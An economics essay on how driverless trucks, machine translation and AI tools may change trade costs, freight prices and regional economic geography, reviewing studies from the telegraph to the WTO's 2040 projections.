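Driverless trucks save the driver's pay, and they also save time because no driver has to stop to rest. US rules require drivers to take 10 hours off after 11 hours of driving. The run from Fort Worth to Phoenix takes over 15 hours of driving, so a lone driver needs at least 25 hours, and a driverless truck could arrive 10 hours sooner. Hummels estimates that each day saved in transit is worth 0.8% of the goods' value, which makes those 10 hours worth about $330 on a $100,000 load. The freight charge for the trip would be about $2,000, so a shipper of expensive goods might choose the driverless truck even at the same price, though a shipper of gravel would not.

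A driverless truck can also earn money during the hours when a driver would be asleep. Suppose a truck costs $50,000 a year to own and insure. That is 50 cents a mile if it covers 100,000 miles a year, and 25 cents if it covers 200,000. Aurora (2025) told investors that its busiest truck had driven nearly 18,000 miles in one month, twice the industry's average rate. The company's plans depend on its trucks averaging almost that much. It expects 200 trucks to bring in about $80 million a year, and at $2 a mile each would have to drive 200,000 miles a year, or about 16,700 a month.

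Yang studied how truckers' desire to return home adds to the cost of freight. A trucker from California who accepts a load to Massachusetts has to find a load back or wait for one, and so will ask for more money. Routes that bring many drivers home are cheaper.

To measure this preference, Yang used records of 3.2 million highway inspections from 2019, which show where each tractor is registered and where inspectors stopped it. If drivers didn't care about being home, Californian tractors would make up the same share of the trucks on the road in Massachusetts as in California. The more these shares differ, the stronger the preference must be. Yang combined the inspections with data on freight prices and routes and found that starting a day at home is worth about $93 to drivers, nearly half their average daily wage of $200.

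Drivers' preference for home makes shipping cheaper from some states and more expensive from others. Many drivers live in California, so trucks are easy to find there, and Yang estimates that its shippers pay 9% less to send goods out than they would if drivers were indifferent to home. Shippers in Massachusetts, where few drivers live, pay an estimated 9.6% more. Driverless trucks would remove both differences.

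Yang then simulated an American market in which every long-distance truck drives itself.

| Change | Effect on average freight prices |
|---|---|
| Costs per mile fall by 25% | −14.0% |
| No need to go home | −7.7% |
| Daily driving time doubles from 11 to 22 hours | −7.2% |
| All three together | −28.6% |

Yang estimates the home preference from data but takes the 25% and the 22 hours as assumptions from earlier studies. Published figures for the saving per mile range from 15% to 33%. So about half of the 28.6% depends on a number that nobody has yet observed on a road. Yang also assumes that many small carriers compete, so that savings reach the shippers. That describes trucking in 2019 fairly well but may not describe a market with a few suppliers of driving software.

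Prices fall most in states with few resident drivers and long average hauls, such as Iowa, Idaho and Arizona. Each extra mile adds $1.17 to the price of a trip before automation and 85 cents after, so remote places gain more than places next to their customers.

In another of Yang's simulations, driverless trucks start in the sunny Southwest and spread north and east later. During this transition, freight prices can rise in the states that don't have driverless trucks yet, because trucks are no longer where shippers need them most. The real rollout, which began in Texas and is spreading along the southern highways, looks much like this simulation.

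### How much more the states would trade

The largest estimates come from Taejun Mo, an economist at Illinois, and four colleagues, who used the gravity equation to predict trade between American states after a 35% fall in transport costs. They estimate the effect at 40.3% of gross domestic product (GDP) in Mississippi and 5.9% in Florida, according to the abstract of their 2026 article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The interstate trade effects of autonomous trucks* (2026).

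The 40.3% figure measures trade, and Mississippi's income would rise by far less. If a Mississippi sawmill sells $100 of timber to a Tennessee workshop, which sells a $300 chair back to Mississippi, trade between the two states is $400, but the sawmill receives only $100.

*The Impact of Driverless Truck on National and State-level Trade* (Dall'Erba, Ridley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, describes the method in more detail. The team used shipments of 42 kinds of goods between the 48 contiguous states in five separate years from 1997 to 2017. For each kind, they estimated how much less two states trade when transport between them costs more, allowing for each state's total supply and demand and for whether the two states share a border. They then simulated a 35% cut in transport costs, which raised sales to other states by $3.9 trillion, or 64%.

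A rough calculation suggests that this is too much. Freight from Fort Worth to Phoenix costs $2,000, which is 5% of the delivered price of a truckload of chairs worth $38,000 and 20% of the delivered price of a truckload of bottled water worth $8,000. Suppose the freight charge falls by 35%, or $700. The table shows how much trade would rise for each load under the two trade elasticities from the first section.

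| Freight's share of the delivered price | Fall in the delivered price | Rise in trade, elasticity of 4 | Rise in trade, elasticity of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (chairs) | 1.75% | 7% | 4% |
| 20% (bottled water) | 7% | 34% | 16% |

For a 35% cut in freight costs to raise trade by 64% with an elasticity of 4, freight would have to be about a third of the average delivered price. The actual share is much smaller. The American trucking industry took in about $800 billion in 2019, and the interstate trade in the 2024 study comes to about $6 trillion before the cost cut. Even if all of that revenue had come from interstate loads, freight would be about 13% of the goods' value, and the cut would raise trade by about 20%.

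The most likely explanation is that, as noted earlier for trade between countries, some of the measured transport cost reflects unfamiliarity with distant places. The 2024 study has no separate measure of distance, so it doesn't separate the effect of unfamiliarity from that of transport costs. Driverless trucks would lower only transport costs.

The ranking of goods and states by gains is more believable than the totals. Mo and colleagues find that relative gains are largest for goods with a low value for their weight, as the table above would suggest. The states with the largest percentage increases in exports include Mississippi, Kentucky, Arkansas, Kansas and Iowa, according to a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign press release about the article. Florida probably gains little because it lies at the end of the road network and earns much of its income from services.

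### A simulation of 3,109 counties

Huang and Kockelman (2019), in *What Will Autonomous Trucking Do to U.S. Trade Flows?*, divided the country more finely, into counties. Their model begins with U.S. goods exports, about $1 trillion a year. To make those goods, firms in each county need inputs from other firms, which need inputs in turn. For every purchase, the model estimates the likely county of origin, then whether the goods go by rail or truck, and, if by truck, whether it has a human driver. Cheaper transport from a distant county makes buyers more likely to choose suppliers there.

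When driverless trucks cost 25% less than ordinary ones, truck freight, measured in ton-miles (one ton moved one mile), rises by 11%, and rail freight falls by about 5%. Total freight rises by only 3.1%, because export demand stays the same and most of the change is buyers switching suppliers or moving goods from trains to trucks. Human drivers keep most trips of up to about 250 miles, and driverless trucks dominate beyond 500.

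The cost of handovers between local drivers and driverless trucks could explain a threshold like this. In the arrangement Yang considers most likely in the near term, a local driver takes the trailer to a yard beside the highway, a driverless truck hauls it to a yard near its destination, and another local driver delivers it. If each handover cost $100 and the driverless truck saved 32 cents a mile, the savings would cover both handovers after about 630 miles.

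Other results suggest that freight responds modestly to cheaper trucking. U.S. Department of Transportation (2024) summarises a Texas study in which driverless trucks cost half as much as human-driven ones. Trucks' share of freight rose from 57% to 61.2%, and their ton-miles rose by 6%.

Huang and Kockelman also estimate that the value of goods leaving by truck rises by 38% in Washington, DC, 22% in Nashville and 18% in Indianapolis, but falls by 21% in Miami, 12% in Detroit and 11% in Houston. It also falls slightly in Dallas and San Antonio. In the 2024 gravity study, however, Texas gains more in dollars than any other state. The two models therefore predict opposite directions of change for Texas, where self-driving trucks already run.

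Neither deserves much trust on this point. The city figures in particular come from a model with a visible fault. In the sector that includes furniture and clothing, almost all truck shipments switch to rail after trucking becomes cheaper, because the model's parameters imply that these shippers prefer slower, more expensive transport. When Huang and Kockelman cut the cost of driverless trucks from 75% to 50% of the cost of ordinary ones, trucks' share of ton-miles fell slightly, from 55.1% to 54.8%. Errors of this kind matter little for a national total but could easily reverse the sign of the estimate for one city.

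| | Dall’Erba and colleagues | Yang | Huang and Kockelman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed change | Transport costs fall by 35% | Costs per mile fall by 25%, trucks run 22 hours a day and needn't go home | Trucking costs fall by 25% |
| What buyers and shippers can change | Which state they buy from | Whether to send a load by truck | Where they buy, and whether goods go by rail or truck |
| Main result | Interstate trade rises by 64% | Truck shipments rise by 16% | Truck ton-miles rise by 11%, all freight by 3% |

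The one consistent result across the models is that places in the interior, such as Iowa, Kansas City and Kentucky, tend to do well, because they are far from many of their customers and so cheaper freight saves them more. National gains look small. Yang puts the benefit to shippers at $16.65 billion a year, less than 0.1% of American GDP, although that covers only long-distance loads that fill a truck.

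### Can cheaper trucks redraw the map?

None of these models could show that "Self-driving trucks will redraw US economic map", as the headline of the press release about Mo's article puts it. Gravity models of this kind take each state's capacity to produce as given and estimate where its goods will go. In Yang's model, each load has a fixed origin and destination. In Huang and Kockelman's, a county's output changes as buyers come and go, but its population stays the same and no firm builds a factory because neighbouring firms have built theirs.

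The three models therefore leave out the forces that emptied the western region in Krugman's model. When trucking gets cheaper, a furniture firm in a small Kansas town can sell to more cities, which all three models would count as a gain. The firm might also close its Kansas plant and supply the same customers from a larger one in Chicago. China's highways had a similar effect on its hinterland prefectures, which are probably the first place to look for the same effect from driverless trucks.

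History suggests that any change in economic geography would be slow. *The Persistent Geography of Subnational Trade* (2026) compares trade between American states in seven government surveys from 1993 to 2022. The rankings of state pairs by how much they traded in 1993 and 2022 have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. At least 98.5% of the value traded in 2022 moved between states that already traded with each other in 1993. Distance reduced trade as much in 2022 as in 1993, despite thirty years of better logistics.

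The stability is greatest for differentiated goods, such as chairs made to a shop's own design, which depend on a lasting relationship between buyer and supplier. It was lower for goods that people buy mainly on price. The study also runs the gravity equation in reverse to estimate the trade costs that would explain the observed flows. These estimates fluctuate and don't follow known changes in transport costs, which is further reason to doubt that a fall in freight charges would raise trade by as much as distance appears to reduce it.

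But some of the stability comes from coarse data. Nearly every pair of states trades something, so it is not surprising that most trade in 2022 followed links that existed in 1993. California and Texas will rank high in any year because they are large. If a factory moves from a small Kansas town to Kansas City, Kansas, the state's trade does not change, however much the move matters to the town. Even the population losses in China's hinterland would barely show in such a ranking. The study is good evidence against a dramatic change in which states trade with each other, but it provides little evidence about trade between towns.

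Trucks still needed drivers between 1993 and 2022. If freight prices fell by about 30%, trade could respond more than it did to earlier, more gradual improvements.

### Truck stops, warehouses and existing hubs

Some highway towns depend on the rule that requires truck drivers to stop and rest. If 300 drivers a night park in a town and spend $40 each on food, showers and supplies, they bring in about $4.4 million a year, which can support many jobs for cooks, cashiers and mechanics. A driverless truck still needs fuel and repairs, but its owner can provide them at the yards where the trip starts and ends. The jobs would then move to the edges of the cities at either end of the route, where local drivers also collect the trailers.

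The portage towns survived a similar loss, but they had had time to attract other trades, and a truck stop with two motels may not have had that time. Yang also mentions the economist Edward Glaeser's example of Boston, which had many sailors and declined in the nineteenth century as larger ships reduced the need for sailing skills.

Other towns, where the drivers live, would also lose income. Active long-distance truckers are concentrated in California, Texas, Illinois and Florida. When an Illinois driver hauls a load across Nebraska, the wage goes back to Illinois, so Illinois would lose it if the truck drove itself.

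Driverless trucks could concentrate warehouses in fewer towns. At 60 miles an hour, a driver can go 660 miles in an 11-hour day, while a driverless truck running for 22 hours can go 1,320. Doubling the distance quadruples the area within a day's reach. A furniture wholesaler with four regional warehouses might then manage with one or two, saving on rent and stock. The remaining warehouses would be larger, but the other towns would lose theirs. Mo similarly says in the press release that a major transport hub today might not be one in future.

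Driverless trucks are adding to the traffic of existing hubs. Two more carriers have signed up to use Aurora's trucks between Dallas and Laredo, on the Mexican border, according to Dallas Innovates' *Aurora Innovation Keeps on Trucking with Autonomous Freight Transport in North Texas*. Busy routes come first because a company has to test a route and set up yards at both ends before the first paid trip, and it recovers those costs faster where there are many loads. Container ships preferred a few large ports for the same reason. Mo adds that if trucks all choose the most efficient road, that road will need more repairs, and less-used roads may lose their maintenance money. A town on a less-used road could become harder to reach while average freight costs fall.

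Railway towns could lose as well. Union Pacific and Norfolk Southern, two of the largest American railways, have cited the threat from driverless trucks as a reason to let them merge, CCJ reports. They have an interest in making that argument, but Huang and Kockelman's simulation also shows less rail freight leaving every major city they list.

### Ports, ships and customs

Automation can save less per ton at sea than on the road, because ships already need few workers for each ton they carry. A driver who earns $200 a day and takes two days to move 20 tons from Fort Worth to Phoenix costs $20 a ton. Twenty sailors earning the same daily pay and moving 20,000 tons on a 14-day voyage cost $2.80 a ton. Getting workers home also matters less at sea. Yang cites research finding that ships' home ports are unimportant, since crews fly home only a few times a year.

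Ports have been automating for decades. Rotterdam has used driverless vehicles to carry containers between the quay and the storage yard since the 1990s. Further savings from automation are small compared with those from the container itself. In the earlier example, if automated cranes cut the large container ship's time in port from 4 days to 3, its cost would fall only from $10.50 a ton to $9.75.

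A small saving can still change which ports ships use. In the earlier example of four ports on one coast, halving the $100 cost of moving a container between ships would cut the cost of the hub route for large exporters to $458, just below the $467 for a direct sailing, so they would switch. Automated terminals could therefore further concentrate shipping in ports that already have enough traffic to pay for the equipment.

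Faster customs clearance may offer more than either self-driving trucks or automated ports. If software cleared a container two days sooner, the time saved would be worth 1.6% of the value of the goods on Hummels's estimate, almost as much to the chair maker as a 35% cut in trucking charges. Much of the waiting has causes that software can't fix, such as physical inspections or a shortage of officials. But a country where goods wait ten days at the border has far more to gain than one where they wait a few hours.

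## Information frictions: from the telegraph to machine translation

Cheaper trucking and faster customs help only firms that already have a distant customer. Before a chair maker can ship anything, it has to find a buyer, describe its chairs in a language the buyer reads, and convince the buyer that the chairs will arrive as described. Information frictions are the costs of finding, understanding and trusting a distant buyer or seller.

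Unlike freight, many information frictions are fixed costs, which a seller pays once per market or per relationship. Every chair a workshop ships takes up room in a truck, but once the workshop has translated its catalogue, a thousand buyers can read it for the same cost as one. Similarly, a workshop that has found a reliable wholesaler doesn't have to search again for the next order.

Information frictions also differ from coordination costs, the costs of directing and checking work split between people, firms or places. For example, information frictions make it harder for a firm to find a varnish supplier, and coordination costs arise later, when the firm has to make sure the right varnish arrives every week.

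### Cotton prices by cable

The effect of information is usually hard to measure, because places that get little news from each other tend to have poor transport links too. The transatlantic telegraph is a cleaner case because it sped up news between Liverpool and New York but not cargo ships. *Real Effects of Information Frictions* (Steinwender, 2018) studies the telegraph's effect on the cotton trade.

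Merchants who bought cotton in New York to ship to Liverpool had to guess what it would sell for when it arrived. The latest Liverpool prices came by steamship and were about ten days old. In an article for LSE, Steinwender describes a day in September 1865 when demand from cotton mills sent the Liverpool price up sharply. The New York price didn't move because the news hadn't arrived yet.

On 28 July 1866, after almost ten years of snapped cables and other failures, a working transatlantic telegraph cut the delay in news to about one day. Few people had expected it to succeed, so merchants couldn't have prepared for it. Steinwender collected daily prices, shipments and news arrivals from newspapers for the year before and the year after.

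| | Before the telegraph | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news | 10 days | 1.3 days |
| Average price gap, Liverpool minus New York | 2.56 pence a pound | 1.65 pence a pound |
| Average daily exports, New York to Liverpool | 460 bales | 632 bales |

The average price gap fell by 35%, and its variance, a measure of how much it fluctuated, fell by 93%. The fall in the average is the weaker result because cotton also became cheaper, so the gap fell only from 16% to 14% of the New York price. But merchants paid most transport charges by weight, so cheaper cotton would not have reduced those charges, and the gap still shrank after Steinwender subtracted transport costs.

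The American Civil War had ended only three months before her data begin, so trade might have been recovering anyway. To rule this out, she used delays that had nothing to do with the cotton market. When bad weather slowed the steamships, the price gap fluctuated more, and when the cable broke down, prices in the two markets diverged again.

Claudia Steinwender estimates that the transatlantic telegraph was worth 8% of the value of American cotton exports. About three quarters of that gain came from shipping cotton in the weeks when demand in Liverpool was highest, and the rest came from extra trade.

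Cotton was an easy case, though, because both exchanges graded it on the same scale, so merchants could learn almost everything they needed to know from its price. The telegraph would have helped less with chairs, since buyers could not have judged their comfort from a telegram.

### Why cheaper search brings in small sellers

Suppose two workshops in a provincial town could each earn $10 more per chair in a distant city than at home, after paying for freight. Finding a buyer there costs $500. One workshop makes 20 chairs a year and the other makes 2,000.

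| Yearly gain from selling in the city | 20 chairs | 2,000 chairs |
|---|---|---|
| At first | −$300, so it sells at home | $19,500 |
| Finding a buyer costs $100 instead of $500 | $100, so it starts selling in the city | $19,900 |
| Freight costs $5 less per chair | −$200, so it still sells at home | $29,500 |

Cheaper search brings the small workshop into the city market but hardly affects the large one. Cheaper freight raises the large workshop's gain by half and can also bring in new sellers, though fewer than cheaper search does. A workshop initially needs to make at least 50 chairs for selling in the city to be worthwhile. The freight cut alone lowers that minimum to 34, and the cut in search costs alone lowers it to 10.

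Allen (2011), in *Information Frictions in Trade*, found a similar pattern among farmers in the Philippines. In his model, a farmer can sell rice locally or pay a fixed cost to learn the price in another province, then either sell there or pay again to check another. Farmers with more rice gain more from a good price, so they search longer.

He tested the model on records of the crops that ships carried between Philippine provinces from 1995 to 2009. About half of the provinces that imported a crop also exported it within the same year, which none would have done if everyone had known all the prices. Price changes also passed only weakly from exporting provinces to the provinces they supplied. When local rainfall moved the price of corn relative to rice by 10% in an exporting province, the relative price in the province it supplied moved by less than 3%. In a similar test for corn and hay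 in American states, the relative price moved by about 8%.

In an earlier version of his paper, Allen attributed 93% of the decline in trade as distance increases to farmers being less likely to search distant provinces, and 7% to transport costs. This probably overstates the role of information, because the chance of searching a province in the model covers every reason for preferring it, including family ties and cheap shipping. The published version, Allen (2014), estimates that information frictions cause roughly half of the price differences between regions.

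In his simulations, halving search costs raises average welfare by 0.12% and halving transport costs raises it by 0.17%. Both gains are small because the size of the harvest stays the same. Lower search costs help the smallest farmers most and leave the largest, who face more competition, slightly worse off, while lower transport costs mainly help large farmers. Mobile phones had an effect similar to lower search costs. After a province got its first phone tower, the share of farmers who went looking for a trader rose by 5.7 percentage points, and the increase was larger among those with less to sell.

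Better information can also help very small cross-border traders. Wiseman (2023), in *Border Trade and Information Frictions*, ran a randomised trial that gave traders on the Kenya-Uganda border information on local prices and tariff costs by phone. The traders switched markets and routes more often and made much larger profits, and local consumer prices fell.

### eBay's translator

Countries that share a language trade more with each other, but they may also share history and laws, so it is hard to tell how much the language itself matters. In 2014 eBay replaced the software that translated its listings for foreign shoppers. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, used this change to measure the effect of language alone.

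When a shopper in Peru typed a search in Spanish, eBay's new system translated it into English, found matching American listings and translated their titles into Spanish. It translated "ropa femenina" as "women's clothing", while the old translator, Microsoft's Bing, had given "clothes female". Language experts accepted 91% of the new system's translations of common searches, compared with 84% of Bing's, a modest improvement.

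eBay introduced the system in Russia in January, Latin America in May and the European Union in July. Brynjolfsson and colleagues concentrated on Latin America, because Russia's annexation of Crimea disrupted trade soon after the Russian launch. They compared the change in American sellers' eBay exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America with the change in their exports to countries that didn't get the new system. The two had moved in parallel during the previous year.

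Over the next six months, the number of items sold to Latin America rose by 17.5% relative to the comparison countries, and their value rose by 13.1%. The average price fell slightly, possibly because more American sellers were competing for the same shoppers. Comparing eBay sales with all American exports to the same Latin American countries gave a similar rise in value, 11.8%. In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019) lowered their main estimate to 10.9%.

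The working paper equated the effect with a 37% cut in the distance between countries, using an earlier finding that a 10% cut in distance raises eBay trade by about 3.5%. With the published estimate of a 10.9% gain and a compounding distance effect, the equivalent cut is about 26%. Both figures make the translator look more powerful than it was, because distance affects eBay trade unusually little. Ordinary trade is roughly inversely proportional to distance, so the same gain there would correspond to a cut of only about 10%.

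The pattern of gains suggests that language was the cause. Exports rose more for clothing and antiques, which need describing, than for phones and books, which have standard product codes. They also rose more for cheap items, inexperienced buyers and listings with long titles. The World Economic Forum (2020) reports a gain of 1.06% for each additional word in the title.

All the sellers in the main analysis were American, so the study shows firms in a large, rich economy reaching buyers in poorer ones. It doesn't show whether a Peruvian workshop could use the same software to sell to Americans, or what happened to Peruvian shops that lost customers. eBay purchases are also small and simple, whereas a wholesaler ordering 500 chairs has to negotiate and wants someone to hold responsible if they break. Economists writing on VoxEU replied "Don't hold your breath" when Richard Baldwin asked what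 such software would mean for trade.

### What language models have added

Translation software has improved greatly since 2014. The best recent evidence on its effect comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analyses seven randomised experiments that a large online retailer ran in 2023 and 2024. The retailer's platform connects hundreds of thousands of mostly small sellers with buyers in more than 100 countries. Five of the experiments directly concern information frictions.

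| What the language model did | What happened without it | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answered shoppers' questions before they bought, in any language | An automatic message said that no help was available | Sales up 16.3% |
| Interpreted and translated searches in Arabic, Japanese and Polish | Basic translation without regard to meaning | Sales up 2.9% |
| Wrote product descriptions in five languages | Human-written descriptions, or none | Sales up 2.1% |
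| Translated live chats with support staff in the Philippines | Staff worked without translation | Customer satisfaction up 5.2% |
| Rewrote product titles for Google adverts | Sellers' own titles | No detectable effect |

The search experiment is the closest to eBay's, and its effect is much smaller. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the search experiment measured spending per shopper over nine days and eBay's measured a country's purchases over months. But the difference may also mean that each improvement in translation adds less than the one before.

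The chatbot's gain was large because it offered help where there had been none. In another test, a chatbot that could pass difficult questions to a person produced 11.5% more sales than human staff alone, although that estimate is less certain. Most small exporters can't afford staff who speak ten languages, so chatbots may matter more to them than better translation of their listings.

Translated chat lets people sell services as well as goods. The retailer uses Filipino staff because hiring native speakers in each market costs about three times as much. With live translation, a worker in the Philippines can help a customer who speaks only Polish. The 5.2% figure comes from the company's own analysts, who didn't report whether it was statistically significant.

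Fewer than 3% of the platform's active customers bought something while using the new tools. The experiments therefore can't show whether giving every seller the same tools would raise total sales or mostly shift customers between sellers. Studies of railways have the same difficulty separating new growth from growth that moved from elsewhere.

For other services, the evidence predates today's chatbots. *The Impact of AI and Cross-Border Data Regulation on International Trade*, by Sun and Trefler, covers the 35,575 most popular mobile apps from 2015 to 2020. The WTO cites its finding that when some firms build advanced AI into their apps, competing firms improve too.

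Machine translation could help some freelancers and hurt others. A furniture designer in Manila who writes awkward English can now use it to pitch to clients in Texas, but a translator in Manila has to compete with it. The WTO lists translation, transcription and support work among the tasks that AI is increasingly able to automate.

### The WTO's simulation of 2040

In its 2025 report, the WTO tried to add up all these effects by simulating the world economy to 2040 with and without AI. In these simulations, AI makes world trade 34% to 37% larger, with about half of the increase coming from lower trade costs. The rest comes from productivity gains, which are largest in sectors that trade a lot, and from trade in AI services, which a few places produce and many buy.

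The four scenarios differ in how far poorer economies catch up.

| Scenario | What poorer economies catch up on | World trade | Low-income countries' exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology divergence | Nothing | +34% | +24% |
| Policy catch-up | Half of the gap in digital infrastructure and policy | +36% | +30% |
| Technology catch-up | The same, plus part of the gap in how productively they use AI | +37% | +32% |
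| AI catch-up | The productivity of their own AI industries, but not of other sectors | +36% | +30% |

If poorer countries catch up in digital infrastructure and AI adoption, the distribution of AI's income gains changes much more than the total. Without this catch-up, AI raises incomes by 14% in high-income economies, 11% in middle-income ones and 8% in low-income ones. A high-income country that was 50 times as rich as a low-income one would become about 53 times as rich. If poorer countries improve their digital infrastructure, the gains are 12%, 12% and 11%. If they also adopt AI widely, low-income economies gain 15%.

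In the simulation, WTO economists assumed that AI would lower trade costs. They based the size of the cuts on gravity regressions, and assumed that countries with better digital infrastructure would benefit more. These regressions can suggest how much a barrier such as language reduces trade, but they can't show how much of the barrier AI will remove.

The size of the assumed reduction is at least plausible. Half of a 35% rise in trade is about 17%. To produce that, delivered prices would have to fall by about 4% if the trade elasticity is four, or about 8% if it is two. On Anderson and van Wincoop's figures, halving language and information barriers would lower delivered prices by 6%, which is within that range.

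The WTO's projections of AI's effect on trade depend more on what its economists include in the model than on the scenario. In 2024 the WTO projected that AI would raise trade by 14% by 2040, even though it assumed larger productivity gains and more even adoption than in its 2025 model. The 2025 model adds lower trade costs and a fast-growing AI services industry, and its projected increase is more than twice as large. Its four scenarios differ by only three percentage points.

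*AI meets trade* (2026) uses a different model and finds wider differences between countries, with AI adding between 0.1 and 0.95 percentage points a year to growth in income per person, or between 1% and 10% over ten years. Countries that are slow to adopt AI still gain from cheaper imports, but their firms become less competitive, especially in the industries that AI affects most. This resembles the railway example, in which Alder's shoppers paid less but its workshops sold less.

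### Remote sellers and famous sellers

Like the provincial accountant in the first section, a remote workshop gains distant customers when information is easier to get, but it also faces distant competitors. A shopper who used to choose between three local workshops may now see 3,000 on an online platform. Without time to compare them, the shopper may pick the one with the most reviews or the one at the top of the list. The platform's owner decides the order of that list, which gives it power over every seller on it.

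The telegraph didn't favour the biggest merchants. Steinwender found that the cotton trade was about as competitive as a market split equally among twenty firms, and this didn't change after the transatlantic telegraph opened in 1866. One reason may be that the exchanges gave every merchant the same prices for free. In Allen's study, the largest farmers even lost when searching for prices became easier.

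But cotton and rice are standard goods, and a rice farmer has only one harvest to sell, so most buyers will have to buy from someone else even if they all find the best-known farmer. Other sellers can expand much more easily. Suppose ten towns each have one furniture designer with 100 clients, and better search and translation let every client hire any of them. If no designer can handle more than 150 clients, the most famous takes 150 and the other nine keep about 94 each. If software lets one designer serve any number of clients, and half of all clients want the famous one, the other nine have about 56 each.

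Recent evidence on whether small sellers gain more than others is inconclusive. Columbia Business School, summarising the retail experiments, says small sellers were among those who gained most. Fang and colleagues are more cautious in the June 2026 version of their paper, where the estimates often favour smaller and newer sellers but are too imprecise to show a difference. The chatbot and product-description experiments covered only goods the platform itself sold, so they provide no direct evidence on independent sellers.

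Information also doesn't always reach the people who lack it most. IGC's *Do search frictions in retail cause upstream misallocation?* describes a trial in Lusaka, Zambia, that gave retailers other suppliers' prices. This made them up to 8.7 percentage points more likely to switch supplier, but the effect was strongest among those who already found searching easy. AI tools have a similar problem. In the WTO's business survey, 41% of small firms used AI, compared with over 60% of large ones.

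Trust may be the larger obstacle for an unknown seller. Startz, in *The Value of Face-to-Face*, estimates that welfare from imported consumer goods would rise 14% if traders could find suppliers at no cost and rely on them to keep their word. Easier searching accounts for only a third of that gain. A language model can help an unknown workshop write a good listing, but it can do the same for a fraudster, so good writing becomes weaker evidence that a seller is serious. Buyers may then rely more on reviews and familiar names, which new sellers don't have.

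## Coordination costs: splitting work between places, or removing the distant worker

A buyer who trusts a distant workshop still has to tell it what to make, answer its questions and check what arrives. Firms face the same coordination costs when they split their own work between places.

Suppose a chair maker designs its chairs, builds them and answers customers' questions in one building in a large city. When a joint splits, the designer walks to the workshop, looks at the broken chair and changes the drawing the same morning. The firm could save money by building the chairs in a small town with cheap land and moving customer support to a country with low wages. But then the designer would have to describe the new joint in writing, wait for photographs and perhaps visit the factory. Meanwhile, the factory might build another 200 chairs from the old drawing. The support staff wouldn't have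 seen the joint, so they would pass more calls back to the designer.

Baldwin (2012) describes this in *Global Supply Chains* as a trade-off between the gains from specialisation and the cost of coordination. The chair maker should put its activities in different places when the savings on land and wages exceed the extra cost of coordinating them.

The firm could also hire outside companies. It would then pay transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a supplier, agreeing terms and enforcing them. An AI agent that turns a drawing into instructions, answers the factory's questions overnight and compares photographs of finished chairs with the design could lower both these costs and the costs of coordinating with the firm's own branch. We therefore can't tell from lower coordination costs whether distant work will go to the branch or to an outside supplier. *Trading Tasks* (Grossman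 and Rossi-Hansberg, 2006) calls work done in another country offshoring in either case, and uses "outsourcing" only for work given to an unrelated company.

Some evidence, much of it anecdotal, suggests that AI helps people work together at a distance. In *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026), freelancers who often work with people in other countries said AI saved them time clarifying things. They also worried that its suggestions could derail discussions, and wanted a person to stay in charge of the AI.

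### Separating the factory from its customers, then from itself

In *Trade and Industrialization after Globalization's Second Unbundling*, Baldwin (2013) argues that globalisation happened in two steps. Before steam power, moving goods cost so much that each village made most of what it used. Railways and steamships let factories serve distant customers, but production crowded into factories and industrial districts because large-scale manufacturing is complicated and the people running it had to talk to each other constantly. The rich countries' share of world income rose, much as Krugman and Venables's model would predict.

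From about 1985, cheap telecommunications and computers let firms put different stages of production in different countries. Japanese wages were then forty times Chinese wages. A Japanese manufacturer could keep design at home, move assembly to China, and send engineers and methods with it. China's share of world manufacturing rose from 2% in 1985 to 19% in 2010.

This made it much easier for a poor country to industrialise. Korea started building a car industry in 1962 with subsidies and import bans, but its firms were not making engines and gearboxes with their own technology until the early 1990s. Malaysia tried to follow by assembling imported kits, but in 1979 only 8% of the content of its cars was local. After 1985 a country could join another country's supply chain instead of building its own. Between 1985 and 2000, the share of manufactured inputs that factories bought at home fell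 from 73% to 51% in Thailand and from 73% to 32% in the Philippines.

But only seven countries have raised their share of world manufacturing by more than one percentage point since 1970: China, Korea, India, Indonesia, Thailand, Turkey and Poland. All except India are closely tied to the supply chains of Japan or Germany. Baldwin's explanation is that technicians and managers still have to reach the factory quickly, because one broken machine can hold up the whole chain. Brazil is too far from the industrial centres of Europe and North America for quick visits.

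Baldwin's case rests largely on timing. Estimated trade costs stopped falling around 1980, so he argues that cheaper freight can't explain why factories split up afterward. But China's market reforms and the end of communism in Poland came in the same period, and the WTO's index shows trade costs falling again after 1995. The clustering around Japan and Germany doesn't prove that managers' travel is what matters either, since freight costs and delivery times also rise with distance. Cheap coordination was probably necessary for factories to split up in this way, but it is much less clear that it was sufficient.

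If Baldwin is right about the visits, AI could let more countries join. A local mechanic who can show a machine to a diagnostic program, or discuss it with a German engineer through translation software, may not need an engineer to fly in. That would help countries like Brazil most.

### From furniture towns to head-office cities

Something similar happened inside rich countries. Cities used to specialise by industry, so one made furniture and another made cars, and each had its own managers. In *From sectoral to functional urban specialisation*, Duranton and Puga (2001) found that American cities increasingly specialise by function, with management in large cities and production in small ones. The table shows how far the number of managers per production worker was above or below the national average.

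| Population of the metropolitan area or county | 1950 | 1970 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 5 million | +10% | +22% | +39% |
| 1.5 to 5 million | 0% | +11% | +26% |
| 500,000 to 1.5 million | −11% | −8% | −2% |
| 250,000 to 500,000 | −9% | −10% | −14% |
| 75,000 to 250,000 | −2% | −8% | −21% |
| Under 75,000 | −4% | −32% | −50% |

In their model, a head office needs lawyers, accountants and advertising agencies, which are cheaper to use in a city that has many of them. A factory needs suppliers from its own industry, and it can't afford big-city land and wages. Keeping the two together saves on management. If the firm separates them, its head-office costs rise by a factor ρ (rho), because managers lose time travelling, for example. The cost of a chair is then

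(ρ × head-office cost)^η × (factory cost)^(1−η)

where η (eta) is the head office's share of total costs.

Suppose that share is 30% and the chair maker has both its head office and its factory in a furniture town. Moving the head office to a large city would make its services 20% cheaper, and moving the factory to a town without any offices competing for land would cut production costs by 5%. Under the formula, separating them lowers total costs as long as ρ is below about 1.41. The firm can accept an increase of up to about 41% in the cost of running its head office because that is the smaller part of its costs. When many firms separate the two, head offices drive up rents in the large city and push out the remaining factories, which reinforces the pattern.

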